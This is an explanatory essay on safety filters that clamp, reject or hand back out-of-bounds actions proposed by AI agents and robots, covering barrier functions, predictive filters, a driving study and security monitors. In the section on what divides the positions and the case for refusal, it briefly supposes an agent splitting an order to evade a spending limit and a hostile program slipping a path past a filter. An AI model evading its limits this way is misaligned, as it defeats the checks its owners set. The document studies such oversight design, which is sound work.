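# Clamping versus rejecting out-of-bounds actions proposed by an AI agent

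## The choice a filter faces when an action is out of bounds

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by taking actions, such as placing an order, running a command on a computer or driving a motor. Engineers often add a filter, a separate component that checks each proposed action against set limits before it is executed. When an action falls outside the limits, the filter can clamp it, which means executing a version changed to fit within them. It can also reject the action and either do nothing or take a preset safe action instead, or it can hand the decision back to the agent or to a person. Roboticists, machine-learning researchers and developers of software agents have all built such filters, but they disagree on the best response.

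A purchasing agent with a 500-dollar limit might propose to spend 800 dollars. The Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* specification describes such a limit for purchases that AI agents make on a shopper's behalf. Its payment token has a maximum amount, a named merchant and an expiry time. A filter that clamps reduces the payment to 500 dollars. If the order was for eight chairs at 100 dollars each, the owner gets five chairs. If it was for a single 800-dollar laptop, the reduced payment might fail, serve as a deposit or buy a different laptop. A filter that refuses pays nothing, and the order lapses. A filter that hands the decision back also pays nothing at first, but the agent can look for a cheaper laptop or the owner can raise the limit.

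A wheeled robot one metre from a wall might receive a command to drive towards it at 1.5 metres per second. *Collision Monitor Node* documents a filter for this situation in Nav2, an open-source navigation package for robots. In "approach" mode, the filter estimates the time to collision and slows the robot until that time is at least a set minimum, two seconds by default. At one metre from the wall, this limits the robot to 0.5 metres per second, and the limit falls as the robot gets closer. In "stop" mode, the filter holds the robot still until the obstacle has left a zone around it. Because a wall doesn't move, another system has to get the robot out. Handing the decision back would mean asking the route planner or a remote operator for a new command. If the robot is already moving, it has to slow down or brake while it waits.

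### Agents, policies and training

Much of the evidence on these responses comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings (for the robot, its position, its speed and the distance to the wall) and picks an action. The world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that scores how well things are going. The agent's policy is its rule for picking actions, usually a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. Learning means adjusting the policy so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. The standard mathematical description is a Markov decision process, which takes one line to write:

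$$(S, A, T, r, \gamma)$$

Here $S$ is the set of states and $A$ is the set of actions. $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $r(s,a)$ is the reward. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

While an agent is in training, every outcome changes its policy, including those the filter produced. Developers commonly freeze the policy when they deploy the agent, after which the filter changes what happens but not what the agent tends to propose. This distinction is less clear for agents built on language models, because they read the result of their last action and may change course within the same task without retraining. The filter can be used in training, in deployment or in both. *Provably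 Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) recommends using the same filter in both.

### What counts as out of bounds

The safe action set contains every action that the filter would let through unchanged in the current state, so it changes with the state. A speed of 1.5 metres per second is harmless in an empty hall, and if the 500 dollars is a monthly limit and the agent has already spent 300, it can spend at most 200 more.

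For anything that moves, the set also has to look ahead. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, give the example of a drone that has hit nothing yet but is flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it. Every action open to it is already unsafe. Oh and colleagues therefore build their definition on $\Omega^*$, the largest set of states from which the agent can still avoid failure for ever:

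$$A_{\text{safe}}(s) = \{a \in A : \text{every state that } a \text{ can lead to from } s \text{ lies in } \Omega^*\}$$

For most robots of practical interest, nobody can compute this set exactly, so working filters use a smaller set of actions that they can verify. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) explains that such a filter may flag a safe action but never passes an unsafe one, provided that its model of the world covers everything that can happen. Some of the actions that a filter clamps or refuses are therefore harmless, and any comparison of the responses should include how badly each one handles them.

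Hsu and colleagues divide the filter into a monitor, which determines whether a proposed action is safe, and an intervention rule, which determines what happens if it is not. Both rely on a fallback policy, which the filter keeps in reserve to maintain safety. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) applies the same design to language models, with the system's outputs to a person replacing motor commands.

The filter is a function $\phi$ that takes the state $s$ and the proposed action $a$ and returns the executed action. An ideal filter meets two conditions: $\phi(s,a)=a$ whenever $a$ is safe, and $\phi(s,a)$ is in the safe action set for every $a$. These conditions don't determine which safe action should replace an unsafe one. Slowing to 0.5 metres per second and braking to a halt both meet them, as long as each is safe in that state. The safety guarantee that Hsu and colleagues prove covers either choice,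 because it requires only that the fallback stays available, even if the filter never uses it.

The dispute between clamping and refusing therefore has to be settled on grounds other than avoiding the crash. This may also be why it has been studied so little. According to *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), most work on filters has gone into the safe policies behind them, and relatively little into the design of the intervention.

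### Placing the responses

It helps to ask of each response what happens in the world and who makes the next decision.

| Response | What happens in the world | Who decides next |
|---|---|---|
| Clamping | A changed version of the proposed action, inside the limits | The agent, at its next ordinary step |
| Projection | The permitted action nearest to the proposed one | The agent, at its next ordinary step |
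| Refusal | Nothing, or a fallback action such as braking | The agent, once any fallback action has run its course |
| Replacement | Another safe action, which need not resemble the proposal | The agent, at its next ordinary step |
| Handing back | Nothing yet, or a holding action | The agent or a person, about the same action |
| Masking | Whatever the agent picks from a list without the forbidden actions | The agent; the filter has nothing left to correct |

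Projection is a special case of clamping. Nav2's filter also has a "slowdown" mode, which multiplies the robot's speed by a fixed ratio, one half by default. That would turn 1.5 metres per second into 0.75, whether or not 0.75 is the nearest safe speed (here it is still too fast, so the ratio would need a lower setting). Projection solves for the nearest one:

$$\tilde{a} = \arg\min_{\hat{a}} \ \text{dist}(a,\hat{a}) \quad \text{with } \hat{a} \text{ in the safe action set}$$

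A common way to state the constraint is a control barrier function, which measures the margin to danger and so determines which actions are permissible now. Choosing the nearest permissible action also requires a measure of distance between actions. For speeds, this is simple subtraction. For purchases, it is harder to define. If an agent proposes buying an 800-dollar laptop, it is hard to say whether a 500-dollar laptop or a 500-dollar deposit on the original is closer to that proposal. Krasowski and colleagues point out that a suitable measure may not exist when actions are separate options with no scale between them.

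In the safe-learning literature, "replacement" covers two different practices. The filter can hand control to a failsafe controller, which is refusal with a fallback action, or it can draw a safe action at random. A random draw would make little sense for an agent spending someone's money, but in training it makes the agent try more of the safe options. Replacement differs from projection in where the executed action comes from. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines, describes projection as modifying the command while the agent's policy remains its source. If a robot proposes a fast left turn, projection will typically yield a slower left turn, while replacement could yield any safe action.

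Masking removes out-of-bounds actions before the agent chooses. The robot can only choose speeds up to 0.5, and the 800-dollar laptop is never among the purchasing agent's options. The drawback is that the filter must work out a large enough part of the safe action set in advance, while the other responses can start by checking a single proposal.

Refusing an action and handing it back to the agent overlap in practice, because a refusal that gives a reason and invites another attempt effectively hands the action back. Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input*, a guide for developers who build agents on Claude models, describes how an application can block an action and attach a reason, which Claude receives and may act on. The application can also suggest an alternative, such as archiving files that Claude proposed deleting.

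### A refusal has an outcome too

Refusal is more accurately treated as an action than as a neutral option. Krasowski and colleagues note that researchers commonly count "taking no action" as one of the actions, usually the one with every component set to zero. A zero-speed command brakes the robot, whereas withholding a command from a moving robot may leave it moving. After the filter refuses the purchasing agent's order, the price can rise or someone else can buy the last laptop.

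Rejecting an action is sometimes provably safe. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a robot in an unmapped building. Its filter rejects any action that would leave the robot unable to stop within the space known to be free, and brakes instead. If the robot starts at rest in free space, it stays safe indefinitely, but the proof assumes that nothing else in the building moves. On a motorway, a stationary car is a hazard, and refusing to merge has drawbacks too. The same review describes prototype self-driving cars that failed to find a gap in moderately busy traffic and took the off-ramp instead.

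Under vehicle safety standards, a vehicle that approaches or leaves the conditions it was designed for must start a controlled fallback, typically a "minimal risk manoeuvre" (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026, *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*). Handing the decision back needs the same careful design, because the system does nothing while it waits for an answer. In Anthropic's toolkit, an approval request can stay pending indefinitely with the agent paused, which is more suitable for a file deletion than for a moving robot.

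### Who hears about it

A filter that "silently shrinks" an action makes the action smaller and doesn't report the change. These are separate choices, because a filter can also report a clamp or reject an action without reporting it. Reports can go to at least three places: the agent, the user and a log that someone may read later.

Card payments can be clamped openly, with the merchant told that the full amount was not approved. A 2017 Visa guide for merchants gives the example of a shopper who tries to spend $95.50 on a card that has $75.30 left. If the merchant's request includes a flag showing that the terminal can handle partial amounts, the card's issuer can approve $75.30 and reply with a "partial approval" code and the original amount. The shopper then pays the remaining $20.20 another way, or the merchant reverses the payment. Adyen, a payment processor, also requires merchants to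 opt in, according to its current guide, *partial authorizations*.

Anthropic's guide, by contrast, describes how an application can approve an action "with changes". Claude then receives the result without being told about the changes. The guide's sample code redirects commands from one folder to a sandboxed folder inside it. Because Claude does not know about the switch, it may well name the wrong place if it later reports where it saved a file.

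Nav2's filter can publish a status message with its current response and the zone that triggered it, but this setting is off by default. Without it, the filter publishes no status message for either a stop or a slowdown. Nav2's *Collision Monitor* also describes a companion program that reports obstacles without changing the robot's speed, which can be used to flash a light or sound an alarm.

Whether an agent in training can learn that its action was changed depends on what goes into its training record. Suppose again that the robot proposed 1.5 metres per second and drove at 0.5. Krasowski and colleagues describe four options. Training can credit the result to the proposed 1.5, which hides the filter completely, or to the executed 0.5. It can also keep the 1.5 and subtract an intervention penalty from the reward each time the filter acts, or use both the penalised record and the executed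 one. When the filter stays hidden, proposals of 1.5, 2 and 3 metres per second may all produce the same result, a problem known as action aliasing.

### What divides the positions

People who agree on these definitions still disagree about which response to use. They differ on three questions. The first is what an agent learns when its proposals exceed the limit during training. The second is whether the agent comes to rely on the limit or get around it. A purchasing agent might propose 800 dollars every time because the filter will trim the figure, or it might split the order into two of 400. The third is who can be held accountable for the result. If the agent proposes eight chairs and five arrive, no one chose five, because the owner only set the limit and a developer only wrote the rule that reduced the order.

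## The case for clamping the action to the limit

Control engineers usually clamp, because an out-of-bounds command is often mostly right. If a robot proposes to drive toward a wall too fast, its direction may well be what its owner wants and only its speed wrong. A filter that lowers the speed to the limit interferes as little as possible and keeps the robot moving. Engineers can also prove, under stated assumptions, that such a filter keeps the robot safe whatever the agent proposes. This argument applies only when a smaller version of the action exists and is useful, which is true of speeds but not of all actions.

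The simplest clamp executes the smaller of two numbers:

$$u_{\text{executed}} = \min(u, u_{\max})$$

Here $u$ is the proposed command (written $u$ in control engineering and $a$ in reinforcement learning) and $u_{\max}$ is the limit. The limit can vary. *Finite- and Fixed-Time Nonovershooting Stabilizers and Safety Filters by Homogeneous Feedback* (2022) describes a filter that takes the smaller of two commands, one from an ordinary controller that may overshoot its target and one from a cautious controller that never does. The cautious command serves as the limit, which therefore changes as the system moves.

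A fixed cap has to suit the worst case, because a cap that suits open floor lets a robot hit a wall. But if 0.5 metres per second is the right speed one metre from a wall, a robot held to that speed everywhere needs 20 seconds to cover ten metres of open floor.

### The nearest safe command

Most commands have several parts, and projection handles them together. Nearness usually means straight-line distance, written $\|\hat{u} - u\|$ for a candidate command $\hat{u}$.

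Suppose a robot proposes to move towards a wall at 5 metres per second and along it at 3, and the highest safe approach speed is 2. Clamping to the nearest safe command cuts the approach speed to 2 and leaves the speed along the wall at 3, since that motion was never dangerous. Braking to a halt would stop the motion along the wall too, and scaling both speeds down by the same ratio would slow it to 1.2.

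Projection can also avoid sudden jumps in the command. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) gives conditions under which the filtered command is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a small change in the robot's state can produce only a proportionately small change in the command. A filter that switches from the agent's command to full braking lacks this property.

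However, "nearest" depends on the chosen distance, and that choice can be close to arbitrary. Suppose a robot proposes a speed of 2 metres per second and a turn rate of 1 radian per second. As a crude guard against tipping over, its filter requires the two numbers to add up to no more than 2. Straight-line distance splits the cut evenly, giving a speed of 1.5 and a turn rate of 0.5. If the engineer measures turn rate in degrees instead, a change of one radian counts as a change of 57, and the filter takes almost the whole cut from the speed. The robot then drives at about 1 metre per second and keeps nearly its full turn rate, so it follows a different path even though the limit is the same.

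To measure how far a corrected command is from the proposed one, engineers weight the parts of the command, so someone has to decide how much a change in steering counts relative to a change in speed. They may also choose the distance measure for convenience. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a class of linear systems, a suitable measure reduces the optimisation to a simple clip. That makes the filter fast, but it doesn't bring the result any closer to what the agent was trying to do.

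There may be no usable measure of distance between actions that aren't numbers, such as the laptop purchase. *Human-AI Safety* gives the example of a filter that edits an AI assistant's reply to specify a microwave-safe bowl. Most people would call this change small but couldn't say how small.

### A speed limit that falls with distance

A control barrier function gives the filter a limit that tightens as danger gets closer. Put the wall at 10 metres, let $x$ be the robot's position, and define the margin as

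$$h(x) = 10 - x$$

The function $h$ is positive where the system is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it, following the sign convention in *Control Barrier Functions*, a survey of the method by Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019).

The mathematics goes back to the 1940s, when Nagumo proved that a system stays inside its safe set exactly when $h$ is not falling at the boundary. For a filter this comes too late, since it restricts nothing until the robot touches the wall. Some later versions required that $h$ never fall anywhere, which is safe but forbids the robot to approach the wall at all. The modern condition lets the margin shrink, but more slowly as less of it remains:

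$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha(h)$$

Here $\alpha$ is any increasing function that is zero at zero. The simplest choice is a constant times $h$, and a short calculation shows why it works. If $dh/dt \ge -\alpha h$, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(e^{\alpha t} h\right) = e^{\alpha t}\left(\frac{dh}{dt} + \alpha h\right) \ge 0, \quad \text{so} \quad h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$$

A margin that starts out positive therefore stays positive.

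For the robot, driving towards the wall at speed $v$ shrinks the margin at the same rate, so $dh/dt = -v$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ per second, the condition becomes

$$-v \ge -0.5(10 - x), \quad \text{or} \quad v \le 0.5(10 - x)$$

| Position | Margin | Highest permitted speed | A proposed 5 m/s becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 10 m | 5 m/s | 5 m/s |
| 6 m | 4 m | 2 m/s | 2 m/s |
| 9 m | 1 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
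| 10 m | 0 m | 0 m/s | 0 m/s |

In this one-dimensional case, projection is the same clip with a cap that depends on $x$, $\min(v,\ 0.5(10-x))$. Nav2's "approach" mode applies this rule by default, because keeping the time to collision at two seconds or more limits speed to half the remaining distance per second.

If the agent keeps proposing 5 metres per second, the remaining distance halves about every 1.4 seconds and never reaches zero. Proposing 50 metres per second produces the same path. The engineers' guarantee therefore needs no assumption about the agent, which could be badly trained or malicious. The drawback in training is action aliasing. A filter that refuses can offer the same guarantee, but with clamping the robot still gets close to the wall, which matters if its job is to pick something up there.

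The condition also helps after the robot has crossed the limit. Suppose the limit is a painted line and sensor noise lets the robot roll 0.2 metres past it. The margin is now −0.2, so the permitted speed is at most −0.1 metres per second, and the robot has to back up. Ames and colleagues count this as a practical advantage because real systems get pushed out of their safe sets.

The sign convention varies between papers. Barrier certificates, an older related method, use $B = -h$, which makes safe states negative. The robot's condition then becomes $dB/dt \le -\alpha B$ and gives the same speeds. The first control barrier functions instead used a quantity that grows to infinity at the boundary. Mixing up the conventions produces a filter that permits the actions it should block.

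Cars were an early application of the method. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) combined the safety condition and the controller's goal in a single optimisation that a vehicle could solve in real time. The controller pursued its goal only as far as the safety condition allowed.

### What the guarantee assumes

The proof treats time as continuous, but real filters work in steps. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) analyses the simple kind of robot used here, whose speed follows its command exactly. After a step of length $\Delta t$, the margin is at least $(1 - \alpha \Delta t)$ times the old one, plus an error term that is zero here because $h$ is a straight line. This bound helps only if $\alpha \Delta t$ is no greater than 1, so with $\alpha = 0.5$ the filter has to act at least every two seconds. If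 it acted every three seconds, it would approve 2 metres per second at the 6-metre mark, and the robot would travel 6 metres towards a wall 4 metres away. Simulators typically use steps of a hundredth of a second or less, so this condition is easy to meet.

A harder assumption to meet is that the robot can change speed instantly. Suppose it is travelling at 5 metres per second at the 6-metre mark, and its brakes can slow it by 2 metres per second every second. The filter calculates a margin of 4 metres and commands a speed of 2 metres per second, but the robot needs 6.25 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at 3 metres per second.

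The margin function is at fault here. If the agent's command sets the acceleration instead of the speed, $dh/dt = -v$ doesn't contain the command at all, so the filter has nothing to adjust. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) points out that a constraint of this kind can be impossible to enforce even with unlimited motor power. One remedy is to subtract the stopping distance:

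$$h(x, v) = 10 - x - \frac{v^2}{4}$$

For the robot at 6 metres and 5 metres per second, this margin is −2.25, which correctly shows that the crash is already unavoidable. A filter using this margin from the start would have slowed the robot earlier. But someone has to think of including the stopping distance, and if nobody does, the proof won't show that it's missing.

Old sensor readings cause a similar error. If the robot is moving at 2 metres per second and its position estimate is half a second old, the filter uses a gap of 4 metres when the real gap is 3. It then permits 2 metres per second instead of the 1.5 that the rule would allow for the real gap.

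The filter also needs at least one safe command to choose from. A wheeled robot can usually slow to zero, but a fixed-wing drone can't stay airborne below a certain speed. If the barrier condition permits at most 10 metres per second and the drone needs 12 to stay up, no safe command exists. Mousavi and colleagues say these optimisations can fail because safety conditions conflict with the limits of motors, and for linear systems they provide tests that an engineer can run beforehand. *Physical AI* lists a fallback for failed optimisation among the things every filter needs, so in practice a well-built clamp also rejects an action when it can't find a safe replacement.

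### Checking that a safe plan remains

Finding a good barrier function for a complicated machine is difficult. A predictive safety filter avoids the need for one by asking a more direct question: after this action, is there still a safe plan? Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, proposed such a filter for reinforcement learning. At every step it searches for a sequence of $N$ commands:

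$$\min_{u_0, \dots, u_{N-1}} \|u_0 - u\|^2$$

The sequence has to meet three conditions:

- each predicted state follows from the one before, according to the filter's model of the machine;
- every predicted state and every command stays within its limits;
- the last state lies in a small set where a simple controller is known to keep the machine safe, such as standing still.

Only the first command in the sequence has to resemble the agent's proposal. The rest is an escape route, kept as a backup. If an escape route exists after the proposed action, the filter executes that action unchanged. Otherwise, it executes the nearest action that leaves an escape route.

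The robot is at 6 metres again, now driving at 3 metres per second with the same brakes. The agent proposes to hold that speed for another half second, which would bring the robot to 7.5 metres. Braking from there would stop it at 9.75 metres, so a plan exists and the filter doesn't intervene. Half a second later the agent makes the same proposal, which would take the robot to 9 metres with 2.25 metres still needed to stop. The filter now has to intervene, and the gentlest braking that still leaves a plan is about 1.6 metres per second squared, four-fifths of the brakes' maximum.

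When the search finds no new plan, Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter searches again over a shorter horizon, where the unused part of the last plan is still valid. If the filter finds no new plan before the last one runs out, the machine has reached the safe end set and the simple controller takes over. With a perfect model, every action the filter approves therefore has a checked plan for reaching the safe set. With an uncertain model, Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the limits along the plan and guarantee safety only with a chosen probability.

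Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, compare predictive filters with barrier functions and with reachability analysis, which computes in advance all the states from which the machine can stay safe. Reachability analysis gives close to the largest safe set, so it interferes least, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the machine. A barrier function is easier to obtain but usually covers a smaller set, so the filter corrects some harmless commands. A predictive filter does most of its computation while the machine is running. Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, call this computation substantial and unpredictable, which is a problem because the filter has to finish before the next command is due.

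Predictive filters also depend heavily on the model. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) report in *Predictive control barrier functions* that even minor deviations from the model can make the filter fail. They add a backup problem with softened limits, which allows violations but penalizes them. This problem always has a solution, which steers the machine back to where the original filter works. Schoellig and colleagues note that in convex problems with a large enough penalty, the filter violates a limit only when it cannot respect them all. This seems a sensible way to handle the worst case, although it weakens the guarantee from "safe whatever the agent proposes" to "as safe as possible".

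### Gradual correction and last-moment override

The constant $\alpha$ determines how early a barrier filter acts. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the robot's filter starts reducing a proposed speed of 5 metres per second as soon as the robot leaves the starting point. With $\alpha = 2$, the filter does nothing until the robot reaches 7.5 metres, and then has to bring the speed down four times as fast. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues built a filter around this single adjustable parameter in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025), because many industrial filters intervene only at the edge of the safe set.

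There is a good argument for intervening only at the last moment, because it gives the agent complete freedom for as long as possible. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people prefer this approach to clamping, using 83 drivers in a racing simulator. They drove a BMW around the Silverstone circuit and tried to overtake a less powerful Mazda. A "last-resort" filter did nothing until the car was about to reach a state from which it couldn't avoid a collision or leaving the track. The filter then rejected the driver's action and applied the fallback action it estimated to be safest. The other filter clamped the driver's action to a nearby one that met a barrier condition. Both filters used the same learned estimate of danger.

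Twenty-nine drivers used each filter, and another 25 drove without one. Everyone drove for five minutes unaided, ten minutes in their assigned condition and five more minutes unaided. The researchers told all the drivers that they might receive help in the middle session, so that expecting help would affect the groups equally.

The clamping filter acted during 30.3% of the driving time, compared with 19.7% for the last-resort filter, but its changes were smaller. They averaged 0.184, compared with 0.305, on a scale where steering, throttle and brake each run from −1 to 1. Drivers with the clamping filter reported a significantly stronger sense of control than those with the last-resort filter. They also found the drive smoother and were more satisfied. The last-resort group's sense of control fell from the first session to the second. Drivers without any filter felt most in control, but the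 difference from the clamping group wasn't statistically significant.

The clamping filter cut failures to almost zero, significantly fewer than among unassisted drivers. The two filters didn't differ significantly in failures. The study therefore supports choosing clamping for the driver's experience, with safety about the same under either filter.

The experiment with human drivers doesn't show that small changes alone made the difference, because the clamping filter also acted earlier. Its setting, $\gamma = 0.7$, required the car to keep at least 70% of its safety margin from one step to the next (some other papers use $\gamma$ for the share that the system may lose). When Oh and colleagues replaced the human drivers with a driving program and tried ten settings, the more cautious ones gave a smoother ride but changed the program's input more, so an engineer has to compromise between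 a smooth ride and small changes.

Both filters also displayed arrows showing the direction and size of each correction, so the study didn't test silent clamping. The filters didn't clearly improve skill either. In the last session, without help, both filter groups' lap times got worse and ended up slightly longer than the unassisted group's. The difference wasn't significant, but the researchers suspect over-reliance.

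The filter tried 2,000 candidate actions on the line between the driver's input and the fallback action. Searching all possible actions for the nearest safe one gave unsatisfactory safety in practice. A likely reason is that a search for the least cautious action that passes a learned margin function's test tends to find places where the function is wrong.

Aircraft makers have disagreed for decades about how firm such a limit should be. On the Airbus A320 and later Airbus jets, the flight computers in normal operation keep the aircraft within limits, including a bank of 67 degrees and a load of 2.5 times gravity with the flaps up, however far the pilot moves the stick. A pilot who suddenly has to climb over a mountain can pull all the way back without stalling or overloading the wings. The Boeing 777's control wheel pushes back beyond about 35 degrees of bank, but a pilot can push harder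 to turn more steeply, on the theory that an emergency may require something the designers ruled out. Airbus's limits also depend on working sensors. When ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 in 2009, the A330's computers switched to a mode without stall protection, and the crew stalled the aircraft, which crashed into the Atlantic.

### When the agent keeps pushing at the limit

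Clamping keeps the system moving at the next step but may not keep it moving for the whole journey, because it changes the agent's command without changing its goal. If a robot's destination is on the far side of a wall, the agent keeps proposing to drive forward and the filter keeps reducing the speed, so the robot creeps up to the wall and stays there. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) studies these unwanted resting points, as well as filtered systems that circle endlessly or drift away without bound.

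The robot may also shake. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, describe how this "chattering" arises. The agent steers towards a limit, and the filter pushes the robot back. The agent's command is safe from the new position, so the filter lets it through, and the cycle repeats. Oh and colleagues, who proved for reinforcement learning that filtering need not lower an agent's final performance, cite earlier reports of chattering in agents that are unaware of the filter.

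Chattering wears out machinery. *The Space-Time Transform* (2026) lists gearbox fatigue, heat and structural vibration among the effects on ground vehicles and walking robots. Chattering can also undermine the safety proof, as Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues point out, because engineers may never have tested their model of the machine on commands that change so fast.

Noisy sensors make the chattering worse. *The Space-Time Transform* reports that smoothing the sensor readings before they reached the filter stopped the chattering completely, but the safety rate dropped to 0% and the system overshot its boundary by an average of 176 metres. The filter had lost control of the machine because the margin no longer responded directly to the command.

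An ordinary predictive filter plans many steps ahead but minimises only its first correction to the agent's action. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues changed theirs to minimise the total correction over the next ten steps, simulating what the agent would propose at each. On a small real drone flying near a limit, this change reduced the average width of the oscillation from 16.3 to 3.6 centimetres.

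Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, found a related weakness in barrier filters: making the smallest correction now can lead to larger ones later. For example, a drone that doesn't turn slightly now may have to swerve later. They trained a neural network to estimate how much correction each state will eventually require, and had the filter use that estimate when choosing a correction. The barrier condition still applies, so a bad estimate can cause unnecessary correction but can't make the filter unsafe. In a simulation with two obstacles, total correction fell by about half on average over 100 starting points not used in training.

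To achieve this, the filter sometimes changes a command that is safe at that moment, so it no longer meets the condition that safe actions pass through unchanged. That condition was a large part of what "interfering as little as possible" meant.

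## The case for refusing the action

Security engineers usually refuse an out-of-bounds action rather than change it, because nobody chose the changed version. This matters little when limiting a robot's speed, but purchases, file operations and typed commands often have no harmless smaller version. In those cases, doing nothing is usually safer than carrying out part of a plan. The main objection is that doing nothing can also cause harm, for example when a car is heading for an obstacle.

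### Actions that cannot be shrunk

Suppose the purchasing agent's eight chairs were meant for a dinner for eight. If the filter cuts the order to five, the owner has spent the whole 500-dollar allowance, can't seat all the guests and may not find three matching chairs later. If the filter refuses the order, the owner still has the money.

Clamping a deletion can be worse than refusing it. If an agent proposes to delete an old software project of 1,000 files and its limit is 500 deletions, a clamping filter deletes the first 500 files the computer lists. The project no longer runs, and if the agent picked the wrong one, the owner has lost it. Refusing the action leaves all 1,000 files in place.

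Reducing one part of a two-part trade can increase the risk. Suppose an agent buys 10,000 dollars of one oil company's shares and sells short 10,000 dollars of another's, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. The owner is betting only that the first company will do better than the second. If both shares fall by 10%, the loss and the gain cancel out. If a filter cuts the short sale to 2,000 dollars, the same fall costs the owner 800 dollars. Refusal helps here only if the filter refuses both orders together. If it approves the purchase and then refuses the short sale, the loss rises to 1,000 dollars.

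Shortening a command to fit a limit can make it more destructive. On a Unix computer, `rm -r /home/ana/tmp` deletes a folder of temporary files. A filter that cuts commands off at 15 characters would execute `rm -r /home/ana`, which deletes everything in Ana's home folder.

Security engineers also have to assume that the program may be hostile, and a hostile program can exploit the changes a filter makes. In a file path, `../` means "go up one folder", so a filter might delete every `../` to keep a program inside its own folder. If the program proposes `....//`, deleting the `../` in the middle leaves another `../`. The filter can check its output again to catch this, but rejecting the path is simpler.

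Projection has another problem when actions are separate options, because it needs a meaningful distance between them. If an agent proposes to pay an account that isn't on the approved list, the nearest approved account by number can be one that differs by a single digit but belongs to someone else. This may be why projection is rare for such actions. Krasowski and colleagues survey eight general-purpose projection methods, all of which work with continuous quantities such as speed or force. Three of the nine replacement methods they list work with separate options.

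Some robotics researchers also favor refusal, even though distances between actions can be measured in robotics. Krasowski and colleagues cite Fisac and colleagues, who argued in 2019 that replacing an unsafe action with the one that takes the machine furthest from danger works better in uncertain real-world conditions. This is likely because projection leaves the machine at the edge of the safe region in the filter's model, where a small error in the model matters most. Refusal can also be the only practical choice when time is short, because the filter only has to check one proposal and have one fallback action ready.

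### Monitors that can only halt a program

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) analyses what such filters can enforce. It considers monitors that watch a program step by step and terminate it when its next step would break a policy. One example policy forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file, which could stop it leaking the contents. The monitor for this policy needs only two states. It permits everything until the program reads a file, then switches to the second state, where it permits everything except sending and terminates the program if it tries to send.

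A monitor of this kind can observe what the program has done but not what it will do next. Schneider proved that it can therefore enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose violation no later action can undo. "Never send after reading" is a safety property, but "Pay for everything you take" isn't, because a program that hasn't paid yet may still do so.

Halting can also satisfy a policy while leaving someone worse off. Schneider describes a rule under which a seller, once a customer has paid, may do nothing except provide the service. The monitor can block everything else the seller tries but can't make the seller deliver, so a seller that stops after being paid obeys the rule and keeps the money. For the same reason, a monitor that blocks every action never violates a safety property.

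Schneider accepted that termination might seem "draconian" when a monitor could notify the program of its error and let it try something else, but he pointed out that some policies leave no permitted next step. If a user may wait at most ten steps for a file, and ten have passed, any further step that doesn't grant access breaks the rule, while halting doesn't. Monitors that could choose between halting and notifying would enforce the same policies as monitors that only halt, but monitors that had to notify couldn't enforce some of them. He also considered monitors that substitute a permitted step for a forbidden one and found no material difference. In theory, then, refusal can't enforce any policies that clamping can't, so the case for refusal has to rest on the consequences.

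### Monitors that edit what a program does

In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) studied monitors that can do more than halt a program. They treated a monitor as an editor that receives the sequence of actions the program attempts and outputs the sequence that the computer executes.

| Monitor | What it can do |
|---|---|
| Truncation automaton | Halt the program |
| Suppression automaton | Halt the program, or drop one action and let the program continue |
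| Insertion automaton | Halt the program, or add actions of its own |
| Edit automaton | All of these |

A suppression automaton can refuse a single action, but clamping requires an edit automaton because the monitor has to drop the proposed action and insert a different one.

Refusing one action can do less harm than halting the whole program. Suppose a program acquires a shared resource, uses it twice and releases it, but the policy allows only one use. A truncation automaton halts the program at the second use, so the resource is never released and nobody else can use it. A suppression automaton drops the second use and lets the release through. An insertion automaton can add the release and then halt the program. Similarly, shutting down an AI agent that has locked a database record may be worse than refusing its next action.

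Ligatti and colleagues require two things of a good monitor. Soundness means that whatever the monitor outputs obeys the policy, so no bad run gets through. Transparency means that the monitor leaves good runs alone, or at least preserves their meaning. (Closing a file once instead of twice in a row would usually count as the same run.) If $\sigma$ is the run a program attempts, $M(\sigma)$ is what the monitor outputs and $P$ is the policy, the conditions are

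$$P(M(\sigma)) \text{ for every } \sigma, \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(\sigma) \Rightarrow M(\sigma) \cong \sigma$$

where $\cong$ means "equivalent to". These are the two conditions that define an ideal filter, applied to a whole run instead of a single action.

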